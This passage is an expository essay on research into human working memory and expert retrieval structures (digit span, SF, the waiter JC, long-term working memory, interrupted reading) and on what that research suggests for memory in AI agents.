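# Retrieval structures in human experts as a guide to memory for AI agents

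## Human working memory and the working parts of an AI agent

A retrieval structure is an organised set of cues that a person learns in advance. As new items arrive, the person attaches them to the cues, and later recalls the items by running through the cues. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, used the idea to explain how people with trained memories can work with far more information than short-term memory holds. Psychologists have since applied it to waiters, readers and chess players, and have disagreed about how much of expert memory it explains.

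AI agents are language models that work through long tasks with software tools. A job that runs for hours or days produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the agent has to keep some of that text in view, store some, and retrieve the stored text when it is needed. Human experts deal with a version of this problem, since people can hold only a handful of items in working memory at a time, and their methods may be a guide to memory for agents. How useful those methods are depends on how similar an agent's limits are to a person's.

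### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory is the information a person keeps available while carrying out a task, such as the running total in a sum. The older term, short-term memory, refers to the storage alone. The classic test of short-term memory is the digit span task, in which an experimenter reads out random digits, one per second, and the listener repeats them in order. Most adults can repeat about seven.

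Working memory is limited by the number of familiar units it holds, which the psychologist George Miller called chunks in 1956, and the limit depends very little on how much information each unit contains. People can repeat about seven decimal digits. Each digit carries about 3.3 bits of information, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so seven digits carry about 23 bits. If memory were limited to 23 bits, people could repeat two or three words drawn from a set of a thousand, at about 10 bits each, or 23 binary digits, at one bit each. They actually repeat about five such words or about nine binary digits.

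Larger chunks can therefore make up for some of the shortage. A row of 18 binary digits is too long for almost anyone to remember, but someone who has learned to read 101 as 5 and 000 as 0 can turn it into six ordinary digits. Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught 20 people schemes of this kind. After five or ten minutes of study, every scheme raised the span for binary digits, though by less than calculated.

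Seven is also a high estimate. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2000) reviewed experiments in which people could neither group the items nor rehearse them, for instance because they had to keep repeating a single word while the items appeared. He found a limit of about four chunks, which he ties to the focus of attention, meaning what a person can attend to at one moment. The two numbers are compatible because people can group items. Telephone numbers, for example, have six to ten digits, but Cowan (2015) notes in *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* that they come in groups of two to four. The same article prints an email from Miller, who had suspected even in the 1950s that the standard seven combined a rehearsed group of early items with the last few items, which were still in auditory memory.

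One widely used test shows how researchers arrive at a number like four. A person sees N coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then a blank screen, then the squares again with one of them marked, and has to say whether the marked square has changed colour. Suppose the person holds k squares in mind. The marked square is among them with probability k/N, and the answer is then correct; otherwise the person guesses, saying "changed" with some probability g. Let H be the share of real changes the person catches and C the share of unchanged squares the person correctly calls unchanged. Then:

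H = k/N + (1 − k/N) × g

C = k/N + (1 − k/N) × (1 − g)

Adding the two equations removes g and leaves k = N × (H + C − 1). Someone who sees eight squares, catches 70% of the changes and is right about 75% of the unchanged squares has a k of 3.6.

Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) note in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* that studies of young adults often put capacity, k, between three and four, though some have found more than five. A rival school, which counts the steps of a task as well as the items in it, puts capacity nearer seven. When Morra and colleagues gave people both schools' tests, the rival test gave an estimate one unit higher than the test with briefly shown squares. They suggest that following the procedure of the squares test takes up one unit of capacity, so part of the dispute is about what to count. Both estimates are very small compared with the amount of information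 involved in a chess game or a medical diagnosis.

### Why long-term memory seemed to be no help

Long-term memory has no known capacity limit, so it is the obvious place to store what doesn't fit in working memory, but for decades most psychologists ruled it out. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch set out to challenge this view in a 1995 paper. Hambrick (1998), summarising the paper, quotes their account of how a century of laboratory work had led many theorists to conclude that long-term memory was too slow and too unreliable, both for storing information and for retrieving it.

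In *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory*, Delaney (2018) judges that few researchers today would call long-term memory slow and unreliable for meaningful, coherent material. The earlier consensus came from experiments that used single items or unrelated pairs, which give a learner little to connect. Delaney cites a 1980 textbook's description of a study in which people forgot half of a list of learned pairs within 48 seconds. Nobody could do mental arithmetic with a memory like that.

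Forgetting a word on a list can also mean either that the word has gone from memory or that it is still there with nothing to lead the person to it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, separated the two in an experiment on 929 high-school pupils in the Toronto area. The pupils heard a recorded list once, with a category name before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words in each category. Everyone in a class heard the same list under the same conditions. Half of them then received answer booklets with blank numbered lines, and the other half received booklets that also gave the category names.

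On the list of 48 words from 48 categories, pupils given blank lines recalled about 16 words, and pupils given the category names recalled about 35. Both groups had studied in the same way, so the first group must have had many of the extra words in memory but could not retrieve them. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible. On a second test, all the pupils had the category names. The scores of those who had started with blank lines rose on eight of the nine lists but stayed slightly below the scores of those who had the names from the start.

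Guessing accounts for very little of this, though a pupil who sees "weapons" might well write "cannon" by luck. On the list with the smallest reliable difference between the groups, pupils with the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Luck would have added about 0.16 correct words, but the actual gain was 1.7.

The printed category names mainly helped pupils recall categories they would otherwise have missed entirely. On lists with several words per category, pupils recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they remembered at all, with or without the names. A few good cues can help a person recall many items, provided the person stored the items in groups under those cues.

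Even with the names in front of them, pupils missed about 13 of the 48 words, and Tulving and Pearlstone left open the possibility that some of what they had heard had decayed or been overwritten. Later experiments found that a cue's usefulness also depends on whether it was present during study. A weakly related word that people had seen beside the target helped them a great deal, while the target's strongest everyday associate, if they had not seen it during study, helped no more than having no cue.

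A cue can also fail through interference, when a person loses access to one memory because others are attached to the same or similar cues. Someone who parks in the same garage every day and tries to remember where the car is will recall Monday's and Tuesday's spaces along with today's. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found the effect even over very short intervals. People studied word lists of different lengths and then had to pick out one particular word. Their errors increased with the length of the list, mostly because they chose another word from the same list, and very rarely because they chose a word that had not been on it. They still knew which words they had seen, but the link between each word and its cue had weakened.

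On the view that Delaney traces to Chase and Ericsson's work, people fail to recall something from long-term memory when they have no cue that singles it out. People who arranged such cues in advance might be able to use long-term memory for tasks thought to depend on short-term memory. Chase and Ericsson suspected that some people already did this, because experts in several fields seemed to exceed the span of seven items, which most psychologists took as a sign of one of the most stable properties of human memory.

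### The working parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a whole answer. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) write this probability as P(w_i | w_<i), the probability of token i given the tokens before it. In practice, the model can take into account only a limited amount of text at each step, called the context window and measured in tokens. Text outside the window affects the next token only through what training has already left in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

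An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model produces some reasoning and an action, such as a web search or a command to a computer. Software carries out the action, turns the result into text and adds it to the record, and the model runs again on the longer record. The harness is the software that runs the loop, the tools and the memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

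Every turn of the loop makes the record longer, and a long enough job will overrun any fixed window. Many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the record with a shorter summary, often written by the model itself, and the agent continues from that summary. Another method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches stored text that matches a query and places it in the context window before the model answers.

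### Long tasks, long windows and lasting memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory", which people who write about agents often use almost interchangeably. A long horizon is a property of the task, which needs many dependent steps. A long context is a property of the model, which has a large window. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, which keeps information from one step or session available at a later one, whether word for word in the window, in an outside store or in the weights.

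A long series of dependent steps, a large context window and a lasting memory can each occur without the others. A beginner's method for solving a Rubik's cube can take a hundred or so moves, each dependent on the last, but the solver can see everything they need on the cube, so neither a large window nor a lasting memory is necessary. A model with a very large window can read many contracts, answer one question about them and keep nothing for the next session. A shopping assistant with a stored note that a customer is vegetarian has a lasting memory, though it may never face a task of more than three steps.

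Real systems mix the three. A harness can carry a long task through a small context window by summarizing the record between steps, though Chen and colleagues say this poses some risk to correctness. They also distinguish a task's horizon, which is a number of steps, from an agent's time horizon, which measures ability. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

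A long task requires an agent to stay coherent, which means keeping its actions over many steps consistent with one goal, the plan for reaching it and the constraints on it. An agent loses coherence when it drifts towards another goal, drops an earlier commitment or contradicts itself.

Suppose an agent spends two days migrating a company's software from old servers to new ones. In the first hour, an engineer tells it never to alter the billing records. The instruction is perhaps a dozen tokens long and would fit in any context window. By the second afternoon, the agent has run several thousand commands, the harness has compacted the record several times, and only small repairs remain. One of these is a script to rewrite every old-format date in the database, including many in the billing tables.

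The agent should leave those tables out, but it could fail to do so in several ways. Compaction may have dropped the instruction, leaving no copy. Or the instruction may be in a notes file, but the harness doesn't fetch it because the current step is about date formats and the note is about billing. The instruction is then available but not accessible, like the words the Toronto pupils failed to recall. Or it may be in the context window with a later instruction to convert all dates, and the agent follows the later one. In all these cases, the instruction is small enough to fit in the window, and the script itself may have no bugs.

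### A likeness of function

Builders of agents usually compare the context window to human working memory, the files and databases outside the window to long-term memory, and the query that searches them to a retrieval cue. Sumers and colleagues divide an agent's information into working and long-term memory in a similar way, following cognitive architectures, an older family of programs that imitated human perception, memory and planning. In one of these, Soar, working memory holds current input, goals and intermediate results, while long-term memory holds rules, facts and a record of past behaviour. Soar's designers had borrowed these terms from psychology, so the shared vocabulary is weak evidence that people and agents remember in similar ways.

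The paired parts do the same jobs by different means. A context window can hold many thousands of tokens word for word, without rehearsal, until the harness removes them. A person attends to about four chunks at a time, and the size of those chunks depends on what that person already knows. The parts also fail differently. An engineer who has forgotten the rule about billing might remember it after seeing an invoice. If compaction has deleted the rule and no other copy exists, an invoice in the agent's window can't help the agent recover it.

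## How a student and a waiter learned to hold long lists

An invoice would remind the engineer only by luck. People with trained memories arrange their reminders in advance. One of the best documented is SF, an undergraduate with an average memory. Chase and Ericsson paid him by the hour to practise the digit span task, and in more than 250 hours over about two years, he raised his span from 7 digits to about 80.

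### From 7 digits to 80

Experts are difficult subjects for research on how memory improves, because they seldom have records of how their skill developed and may have had unusual memories to begin with. Chase and Ericsson avoided both problems by starting with a beginner. They had a little evidence that practice might help. In *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, published in Nautilus, Ericsson recalls finding a forgotten study in which two students practised for four months. One went from remembering 9 digits to 13 and the other from 11 to 15, but the psychologists who ran the study gave no details of how the students did it.

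SF came in for about an hour a day, two to five days a week. The digits were presented at the usual rate of one per second. If he repeated a whole list correctly, the next list was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake it was one digit shorter, so the lists stayed close to the longest he could manage. After each list he described what he had been thinking. At the end of each session he recalled as many of the day's digits as he could.

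For the first few days, SF repeated the digits to himself, as almost everyone does. On day 4 he said he had reached his limit. On day 5 his span jumped by four standard deviations, and he first reported treating some of the digits as running times. SF was a serious long-distance runner who had finished a marathon in under 2 hours 40 minutes, and he knew what counted as a good or bad time over many distances. Another volunteer, whose scores had been much like SF's for the first four days, never found such a method and quit after a couple of weeks with little improvement.

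SF then spent several months extending the codes. He began with three-digit times, added four-digit times on day 20, and around day 60 started to use ages for groups that couldn't be times. For example, 896 couldn't be 8 minutes 96 seconds, so he remembered it as the age of a very old man, 89.6 years. After six months he was coding 95% of all digit groups, with 65% coded as running times, 25% as ages, and 5% as years or number patterns.

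Chase and Ericsson tested whether SF's span depended on his codes. Before he had begun to code digits as ages, they gave him lists that contained no running times, and his span fell by about 20%. It would probably have fallen further if he had not adapted during the session, for example by turning 564 into a mile time of 6:04 and remembering that he had converted it. A few days later they gave him lists made up only of running times, and his span rose from 15.3 digits to 19.5. The skill did not extend to other material. After three months of practice with digits, SF's span for consonants was about six, which is normal.

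### One list, step by step

Around his hundredth session, SF was dividing lists of 30 digits into four groups of four, three groups of three and a final group of five. He knew how he would group the digits before he heard the first one. For example, he would divide 349219465732578289341893560517, an invented list that follows his codes, into 3492, 1946, 5732, 5782, 893, 418, 935 and 60517.

| Place in the list | Digits | Code |
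|---|---|---|
| Fours, first | 3492 | Mile in 3:49.2, near the world record |
| Fours, second | 1946 | One year after the Second World War |
| Fours, third | 5732 | Ten miles in 57:32 |
| Fours, fourth | 5782 | Two people, aged 57 and 82 |
| Threes, first | 893 | Very old man of 89.3 years |
| Threes, second | 418 | Mile in 4:18 |
| Threes, third | 935 | Two miles in 9:35 |
| End | 60517 | None: SF repeats the digits to himself |

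After hearing the 3 and 4 of 3492, SF could tell that the group was a running time and that only a few distances were possible. The 9 narrowed it to a mile time close to the world record, and the 2 gave the tenths of a second. By then the next group was already arriving. When the experimenters stopped him at random moments and asked what he was thinking about, he reported the last one to three digits, the group before them, and any thoughts he had been having about that group's meaning. He was coding each group 4 to 7 seconds after hearing it, and everything earlier had left his short-term memory.

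SF also connects each code to its place in the list. Chase and Ericsson describe these places as the ends of the branches of a tree. The whole list divides into supergroups, here the fours and the threes, and each supergroup divides into groups. SF therefore connects the near-record mile to "the fours, first". A list of 80 digits has 22 groups, and reaching any one of them takes at most four choices. Staszewski (1993), in *A Theory of Skilled Memory*, compares such a place to the call number of a library book.

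To recall the list, SF reverses these steps. Before he speaks, he usually spends between 30 seconds and 2 minutes going over the list one supergroup at a time, beginning with the last. Then he starts at the first place in the tree, which he can always find because he learned the tree long before he heard these digits. From that place he remembers the near-record mile, and from the mile he remembers 3492. He then does the same at the next place. He says the digits within a group at about three per second and pauses for about two seconds between groups. At the end of a supergroup his voice falls and he usually pauses for longer.

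SF needed the tree as well as the codes. In *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, Chase and Ericsson (1979) calculate that someone who can hold seven items, each a group of four digits, should have a span of 28 digits. SF's span stalled at about 18 because he could not keep more than three or four groups in order. He coded three groups of four and repeated the other six digits to himself. On day 32 he began to collect the groups into supergroups, and his span rose again. It stalled a second time when the supergroups grew to more than four groups each. He tried to use the middle one of five groups as a peg, which didn't work, and on day 109 he added another level to the tree.

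SF's short-term memory doesn't seem to have grown with practice. He never coded more than five digits as a unit, and after he had trouble with five groups, he never put more than four groups in a cluster. These numbers are close to Cowan's limit of about four chunks.

Results from two other students help separate the effect of the codes from that of the tree. One practised for about a hundred hours and invented elaborate codes, such as 3 September 1965 at 3:42 p.m. for 9365342. She kept pace with SF up to about 18 digits, stayed there for several weeks and then gave up. Her codes were as distinctive as his, but she decided how to group the digits while hearing the list and had no places ready for them. The other student, a runner called DD, learned SF's whole method from Chase and Ericsson. He improved slightly faster than SF had and reached a span of 104 digits after four and a half years.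 The comparison suggests that a person needs a retrieval structure to get much beyond 18 digits, though it depends on one student who was losing interest by the end. eCampusOntario gives a later record of 240 digits for the memory athlete Simon Reinhard.

### Evidence that the digits were in long-term memory

Distracting SF just before recall did not wipe out the digits, as it should have if he had been holding them in short-term memory. Chase and Ericsson had him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds after the last digit. His span fell from 20.6 to 16.3 digits, and almost all of the loss was in the final group, which he was repeating to himself. Copying shapes for 20 seconds, or rotating them in his mind and drawing the result, made no difference.

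Distraction during the list did reduce SF's span, which fell from 31.6 to 20.5 when he had to repeat a random letter aloud after each group. He needed short-term memory to hold one group while he worked out the meaning of the one before it.

SF also remembered the digits for far longer than short-term memory lasts. In the early weeks he could remember almost nothing at the end of an hour's session, as is normal, but by the end of the study he could recall more than 90% of the digits from all the day's lists. On day 125, after he had recalled the usual 80% or so, the experimenters asked him to keep trying, and in about an hour he recalled all but one of the missing groups. After about four months of practice he could recognise every group from the same day and many from earlier in the same week.

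Chase and Ericsson also tested him with parts of groups from the session. When the last digit was missing, he supplied it 67% of the time after four months and almost every time after 250 hours. When they showed him a complete group at the end of an hour-long session, he always remembered its code and often its place in the supergroup, but he could hardly ever say which group had come before or after it. He had evidently connected the groups much more firmly to places in the tree than to each other.

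### Skilled memory theory

Chase and Ericsson drew the three principles of skilled memory theory from this work. Experts store new information by connecting it with things they already know. They store and retrieve it through a retrieval structure. With practice, they do both so quickly that they can use long-term memory for work that a beginner has to do in short-term memory.

The knowledge can be of almost any kind. Ericsson (1988), in *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, describes a mathematics professor called Rückle who memorised 451697 by noticing that 451 is 11 × 41 and 697 is 17 × 41. But the code has to pick out one group of digits. Untrained people also notice patterns, such as "ascending sequence", but so many groups fit that kind of description that it soon stops being useful as a cue. SF would seldom hear two near-record mile times in one session. When he did, he noted how they differed,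 for instance that one was a tenth of a second faster.

Chase and Ericsson arrived at the principle about speed by asking why SF's span kept rising for another 150 hours after he had completed his codes and his tree, apart from small changes, within the first 100. To see where he spent his time, they let him call up digits on a screen by pressing a button. He pressed quickly through each group and then paused. The pauses were longer for longer lists, but they shrank with practice, eventually to less than a second. In the ordinary task, where the digits come at a fixed rate, any time he saved on coding was available for the extra work that a longer list requires. *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist* later concluded that the time needed for this work probably limits trained spans to about 80 digits.

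In skilled memory, a person can choose a good cue only if they know, when the information arrives, how they will need to find it later. SF always knew that he would have to recall the digits in order. Beginners depend on short-term memory because it doesn't require this foresight. Ericsson points out that such foresight is harder when an expert needs to find information by its content. The expert has to interpret the information correctly while attending to it, and needs more flexible cues if they might want to reinterpret it later.

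### Where the cues fail

SF used the same places for every list, so by the end of a session each place had held many different groups. Such reuse tends to cause interference, and Chase and Ericsson found some. Both SF and DD became less likely to recall a list perfectly as the session went on, and SF sometimes recalled a group from the same place in the previous list. It is unclear how he kept the latest list apart from the earlier ones. Chase and Ericsson could only suggest that a new group overwrites the old one, or that the new group is more recent or stronger in memory.

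Interference did less damage than traditional theories predict. Even on imperfect trials, SF and DD made few errors. In a deliberately difficult test that Ericsson describes, DD heard two lists of equal length, one immediately after the other, and had to recall the second list before the first. His error rate ranged from almost zero to 30%.

Interference also seems to have disrupted only one of the routes to the digits. According to Hambrick's summary of Chase and Ericsson's 1982 paper, the groups SF and DD recalled best after the session were those that had given them the most trouble during it. According to the summary, this was because they had lost the link from a group's place to its digits but could still reach the digits through their meaning. SF's recall at the end of a session fits this explanation, because he ignored the lists and went through the digits as running times, race by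 race from the half-mile to the marathon, and from fastest to slowest within each race.

SF could also follow some links much faster in one direction than in the other. On the 30-digit lists, he took 1.2 seconds to point to the place of a group he was shown, but almost 7 seconds to name the group when the experimenters pointed to its place. Naming the group next to a given one took 4.4 seconds within a supergroup and 10.1 seconds if he had to cross into another. Recalling a list depends on getting from places to digits, which is the slow direction. Ericsson takes the delay as a sign that SF did further work between the cue and the digits.

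The running times also had a weakness, because a description like "near-record mile" fits both 3:49.2 and 3:49.3. Ericsson and a colleague, Faivre, asked nine runners to describe 40 four-digit numbers as running times, with 10 seconds for each. They read the descriptions back soon afterwards and again a week later, and asked for the digits. The five elite runners recalled the first two digits better than the four recreational runners did, but neither group did reliably better than guessing on the last two.

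SF must therefore have been storing more than the running times, and a later study suggests he might also have stored observations about the digits. A sprinter at the University of Colorado, who reached a span of more than 20 digits in about a hundred half-hour sessions, noticed repeated digits within a group, as in 2942, and connections between groups. When she coded both 9023 and 9535 as times for 660 yards, she noted that the second was slower. Early in training, her mistakes were mostly in the last two digits of a group, as expected if the running time supplied the first two and these extra observations had to supply the rest.

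DD, whose skill was later modelled on a computer in *Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV* (Richman, Staszewski and Simon, 1995), had a large stock of such observations. He called groups like 752 "add 'em ups", because 5 and 2 make 7. Staszewski found that DD recalled lists faster when he had made these connections, and that he deliberately searched for them when the place and the main code had failed to bring back a group. The retrieval structure let him go through the list in order, but his recall was more reliable when he had a second way to reach the same digits.

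### A waiter's dinner orders

Digit span is an artificial task, and SF only had to listen during it. A waiter who memorises orders also has to explain the menu, accept changes and put up with interruptions, and customers will notice if the wrong food arrives. Ericsson and Peter Polson spent two years studying JC, a waiter who could remember up to 20 complete dinner orders without writing them down.

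In the laboratory version of the job, cards with pictures of faces stood for customers at tables of three, five or eight. Each order combined one of eight meat dishes, one of five degrees of cooking, one of five salad dressings and one of three starches, giving 600 possible orders. JC asked for each new order when he was ready. Ericsson reports that JC needed far less study time than either a group of students or a group of waiters who regularly memorised orders for three to five people. The waiters came close to JC's low error rate, but the students did not.

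As each order arrived, JC grouped its items with others of the same kind instead of remembering them by customer, and he used a different method for each category. He remembered salad dressings by their initials. For four customers, for example, blue cheese, oil and vinegar, oil and vinegar, and Thousand Island spelled BOOT. He remembered steak temperatures by their positions on the scale from rare to well done, so rare, medium-rare, medium-well and rare became 1, 2, 4 and 1. He remembered starches as patterns, so baked potato, rice, rice and baked potato became abba. He connected the meat dishes mainly with the positions of the people who had ordered them.

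Each code follows the order of the seats, so JC can find the third customer's order by taking the third letter of BOOT, the third number in 1241 and the third letter of abba, which stand for oil and vinegar, medium-well and rice. When he recalled a whole table, he gave all the salad dressings first, going clockwise round the table, then all the degrees of cooking, then the meats, then the starches. For a table of eight, which meant remembering 32 items, he made two codes in each category, one for customers 1 to 4 and one for customers 5 to 8.

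Ericsson and Polson then had the customers order in a random sequence instead of clockwise, so JC could not predict who would be next. He remembered the orders just as accurately and still recalled them clockwise, so he must have been putting each item in its place whatever the sequence of arrival. He took no longer than usual at tables of three and five, but he took longer at tables of eight because he often had two half-finished codes in each category and had to keep rehearsing both. Once he had all the items for one set of four customers, his study time for the next order dropped.

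The experimenters also replaced the meats with animals, the degrees of cooking with lengths of time from a second to a week, the dressings with flowers that had different initials, and the starches with metals. Within two or three sessions JC was almost as good with these lists as with dinner orders, and he recalled them in the same way. But when the experimenters chose categories and formats that his codes did not work for, his performance fell sharply, and in at least one condition he went back to recalling items in the order he had heard them.

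JC's skill was therefore less tied to its subject than SF's, which had not helped at all with letters. JC could remember unfamiliar things if they were structured like a dinner order, with an ordered scale, a set of distinct initials, and a few options that often repeat, but he remembered them much less well without that structure.

### Teaching the method of loci

SF and JC developed their own methods. If skilled memory theory is right, an experimenter should be able to put together a method from the same parts and teach it to other people. Kliegl, Smith and colleagues tried this in West Berlin with two students who had ordinary memories (*Mnemonic Training for the Acquisition of Skilled Digit Memory*, 1987).

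Their retrieval structure was the method of loci, in which a person memorises an ordered series of places, imagines each new item at the next place, and recalls the items by mentally revisiting the places in the same order. Professional mnemonists had used the method to learn very long lists. Ishihara, a Japanese mnemonist whom psychologists studied in the 1930s, recalled 97% of 2,400 digits after six hours of study. Kliegl and colleagues took their students on a tour of Berlin landmarks and had them memorise the route.

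One student learned 30 landmarks along a route and the dates of 100 historical events. He put a 1 in front of every three digits to make a year, then pictured the event at the next landmark. For example, 492 became 1492, so he pictured Columbus in the botanical garden, the first stop on the route. On his first attempt, studying slowly at his own pace, he recalled 72 of 75 digits. After 86 sessions he could recall 90 digits presented at one per second, but the lists contained only dates he knew, and those used at that speed included just 25 of the 100 dates. His span for random digits had risen only from 7 to 10.

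He made the kinds of mistakes one would expect from this method. He sometimes forgot a date, put it at the wrong landmark, or replaced it with another from the set in use. On a few lists, a run of dates was out of position, probably because he had skipped a landmark and shifted every later date by one place.

The other student's method worked for any digits. He learned 40 landmarks along a route and a noun for each number from 00 to 99, such as "rose" for 40, and pictured the nouns along the route. After 70 sessions he could recall 80 random digits presented at one every five seconds. At one every two seconds his method stopped working, and he recalled fewer than six pairs of digits on average.

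Kliegl and colleagues conclude that people can quickly learn a set of codes and a retrieval structure, and that only speed takes long practice. That would explain why SF's span kept rising after he had stopped changing his method. According to Scientific American's *Don't Forget*, a team led by Martin Dresler taught ordinary people a technique that memory champions commonly use, and their memory improved greatly within weeks.

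### People who seemed to be born with it

Some people with remarkable memories have said they don't use such methods. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two mental calculators, Diamondi, who said he saw numbers, and Inaudi, who said he heard them. Each memorised a square of 25 digits and then recalled it in various directions. Someone reading the digits off a mental picture should be able to recite the columns as easily as the rows.

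Ericsson and Chase reanalysed the times and found that columns took much longer than rows. They attributed this to people storing each row as a group. Reading by row requires retrieving five groups, while reading by column requires switching groups for each of the 25 digits. The same calculation fitted the times of SF, untrained students and both of Binet's calculators. It also fitted those of S, a man studied by Alexander Luria, even though S claimed to be looking at an image. The finding counts against the idea that these people read from a mental picture, but it doesn't explain how they learned to store the rows so well.

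The most serious challenge to skilled memory theory came from studies of Rajan Mahadevan, who once recited pi to 31,811 decimal places and could repeat more than 60 digits after hearing them. Thompson, Frieman and colleagues (1991), in *Rajan*, agreed that he used a retrieval structure and became faster with practice. But they found that he used a form of paired-associate learning, linking one item directly with another, rather than coding digits through what he already knew. Two years later, Thompson and two co-authors proposed that Rajan had been born with a superior capacity for digits and letters.

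Ericsson, Delaney and colleagues (2004) tested Rajan again in *Uncovering the structure of a memorist's superior "basic" memory capacity*, which he co-authored. They reproduced the results that had led to the claim, but their new experiments pointed to methods he had learned during nearly a thousand hours of memorising pi. They saw this as consistent with long-term working memory, Ericsson and Kintsch's broader theory of how experts use long-term memory. Practice on that scale could plausibly explain Rajan's memory for digits. SF had a span of seven when his laboratory tests began, but Rajan had already learned thousands of digits of pi before his, so it is harder to show that he started with an ordinary memory.

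## How readers and a pianist pick up where they left off

SF, JC and Rajan showed their skill by recalling what they had just seen or heard. Most experts also have to use the information. A doctor has to diagnose a patient from symptoms, and a reader has to connect each sentence with what came a page earlier. In their 1995 paper, Ericsson and Kintsch extended skilled memory theory to such tasks and called the result long-term working memory (LT-WM).

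### The theory of long-term working memory

Ericsson and Kintsch describe thinking as a series of states, each the end product of lower-level processes, as the meaning of a sentence is the end product of recognising its words. In their view, as Hambrick summarises it, a skilled person stores much of the information from earlier states in long-term memory while working. Only the current state and a few cues have to stay active, and the person uses the cues to retrieve the rest. Ericsson and Kintsch opposed the view that a person can use earlier states only by keeping them active, and loses them when something else displaces them.

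According to McNamara and Kintsch (1996) in *Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, anything that a retrieval structure connects to an active cue can be recalled in a single retrieval from long-term memory, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

Older items attached to the same cues can still interfere, and how experts deal with this depends on the task. Someone who calculates on an imagined abacus replaces each intermediate result with the next, so they only have to pick out the most recent one. They remember little of the calculation afterwards. The digit span task requires people to remember items for longer, so they also connect the items with one another by meaning.

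*Interruption-similarity effects during discourse processing* (Ledoux and Gordon, 2006) lists three conditions a person must meet before long-term memory can do this job. The person must know the subject well enough to store new information quickly, know the task well enough to anticipate what they will have to retrieve, and form cues that will still work at retrieval. Few people meet these conditions outside their own field, so a chess master's working memory is enlarged only for chess.

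Rajan extended his skill to lists of symbols such as @ and # by turning the symbols into digits. His skill with digits did not help him until he could convert the symbols fast enough. Delaney reports that Rajan reached a span of 26 symbols after eight practice sessions.

Ericsson and Delaney (1999), in *Long-Term Working Memory as an Alternative to Capacity Models of Working Memory*, argue that an expert's knowledge, procedures and ways of storing information are too closely bound together to count as separate parts. On this account, practice does not enlarge a general memory store, and experts are still limited by how quickly they can store information and how efficiently they can retrieve it.

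### Storing information for later use

Unlike SF, a doctor listening to a patient can't know in advance which details will matter, and has to store them in a form that will help with the diagnosis. Hambrick mentions work by Patel and colleagues in which people who received the facts of a medical case in random order recalled them in meaningful categories. In physics, novices notice that a problem has a pulley in it, while experts see that it is about forces, which already points towards a solution.

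Delaney stresses that storing information for reasoning is much harder than storing it for recall, and that experts often have to store the same thing in more than one way. Ericsson and Harris taught a woman who had never played chess to memorise chess positions. After 50 hours she could put the pieces back on the board, but what she had stored didn't help her play the game.

Most people have one skill of this kind, reading. Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson (1999), in *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, treat understanding a text as expert performance. Every text has a different structure, so a reader has to build the retrieval structure while reading rather than prepare it in advance, as SF did with his tree of places. Understanding a sentence means connecting it with earlier ones, and the reader later uses those connections to retrieve what was read.

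In one of Ledoux and Gordon's test stories, Susan wants to buy Tom a puppy for Christmas. Two sentences later she has gone to a pet store, and the story ends with "The Dalmatian puppies were the cutest." The word "puppies" reminds the reader of the gift for Tom. In a longer text, readers have direct access only to recent material and the most central points. In experiments, people recognised central statements faster than incidental ones.

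"Retrieval structure" therefore has a looser meaning here than it did for SF. Readers have learned in advance how to make connections, along with the background knowledge that skill draws on, but the cues are new with each text.

### Interrupting a reader

Ericsson and Kintsch proposed testing their theory by interrupting readers. If a reader can use only what is still active, a demanding task in the middle of a text should erase what they need to understand the rest. If the meaning is in long-term memory, the reader should lose only the active cues, and the next sentence should help restore them.

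In their first experiments, published in 1981, Murray Glanzer and colleagues had people read paragraphs at their own pace, and some had to add numbers or do a counting task between sentences. The interrupted readers took longer over the sentence after an interruption than people who read straight through, but they answered questions about the paragraph just as well. Later experiments used unrelated sentences as the interruption, or made people alternate between two passages. According to McNamara and Kintsch, the delay was 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, and comprehension did not suffer.

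Glanzer and colleagues thought that readers carry the exact wording of the last sentence or two in working memory. Reminding readers of the topic after an interruption did not shorten the resulting delay, but repeating the last one or two sentences did. They also tested passages whose sentences depended on one another through conjunctions and words that refer back. People read these passages faster than passages of more independent sentences without interruptions, but more slowly with them.

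Ericsson and Kintsch could accept most of this. In their account, the interruption removes the wording from the small active part of working memory, but the meaning remains in long-term memory, and the delay is the time the reader takes to retrieve it. If working memory were purely temporary, readers should have lost the earlier text, misunderstood what followed and done badly on the questions.

McNamara and Kintsch then looked for interruptions that would disrupt reading more. They reasoned that people who are new to a subject, or halfway through a sentence, will not have connected the latest words to the rest of the text. They asked 72 students to read aloud paragraphs on familiar subjects, such as body fat, and unfamiliar ones, such as Fourier transformations. An unrelated sentence or an arithmetic problem interrupted them either after each sentence or between its subject and verb. For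 comparison, the students also read paragraphs with all the interruptions at the end.

| Text and interruption | Extra time per sentence, interrupted at the end | Extra time per sentence, interrupted in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, unrelated sentence | 0.41 s | 0.54 s |
| Familiar, arithmetic | 1.00 s | 1.13 s |
| Unfamiliar, unrelated sentence | 0.25 s | 1.26 s |
| Unfamiliar, arithmetic | 0.86 s | 1.78 s |

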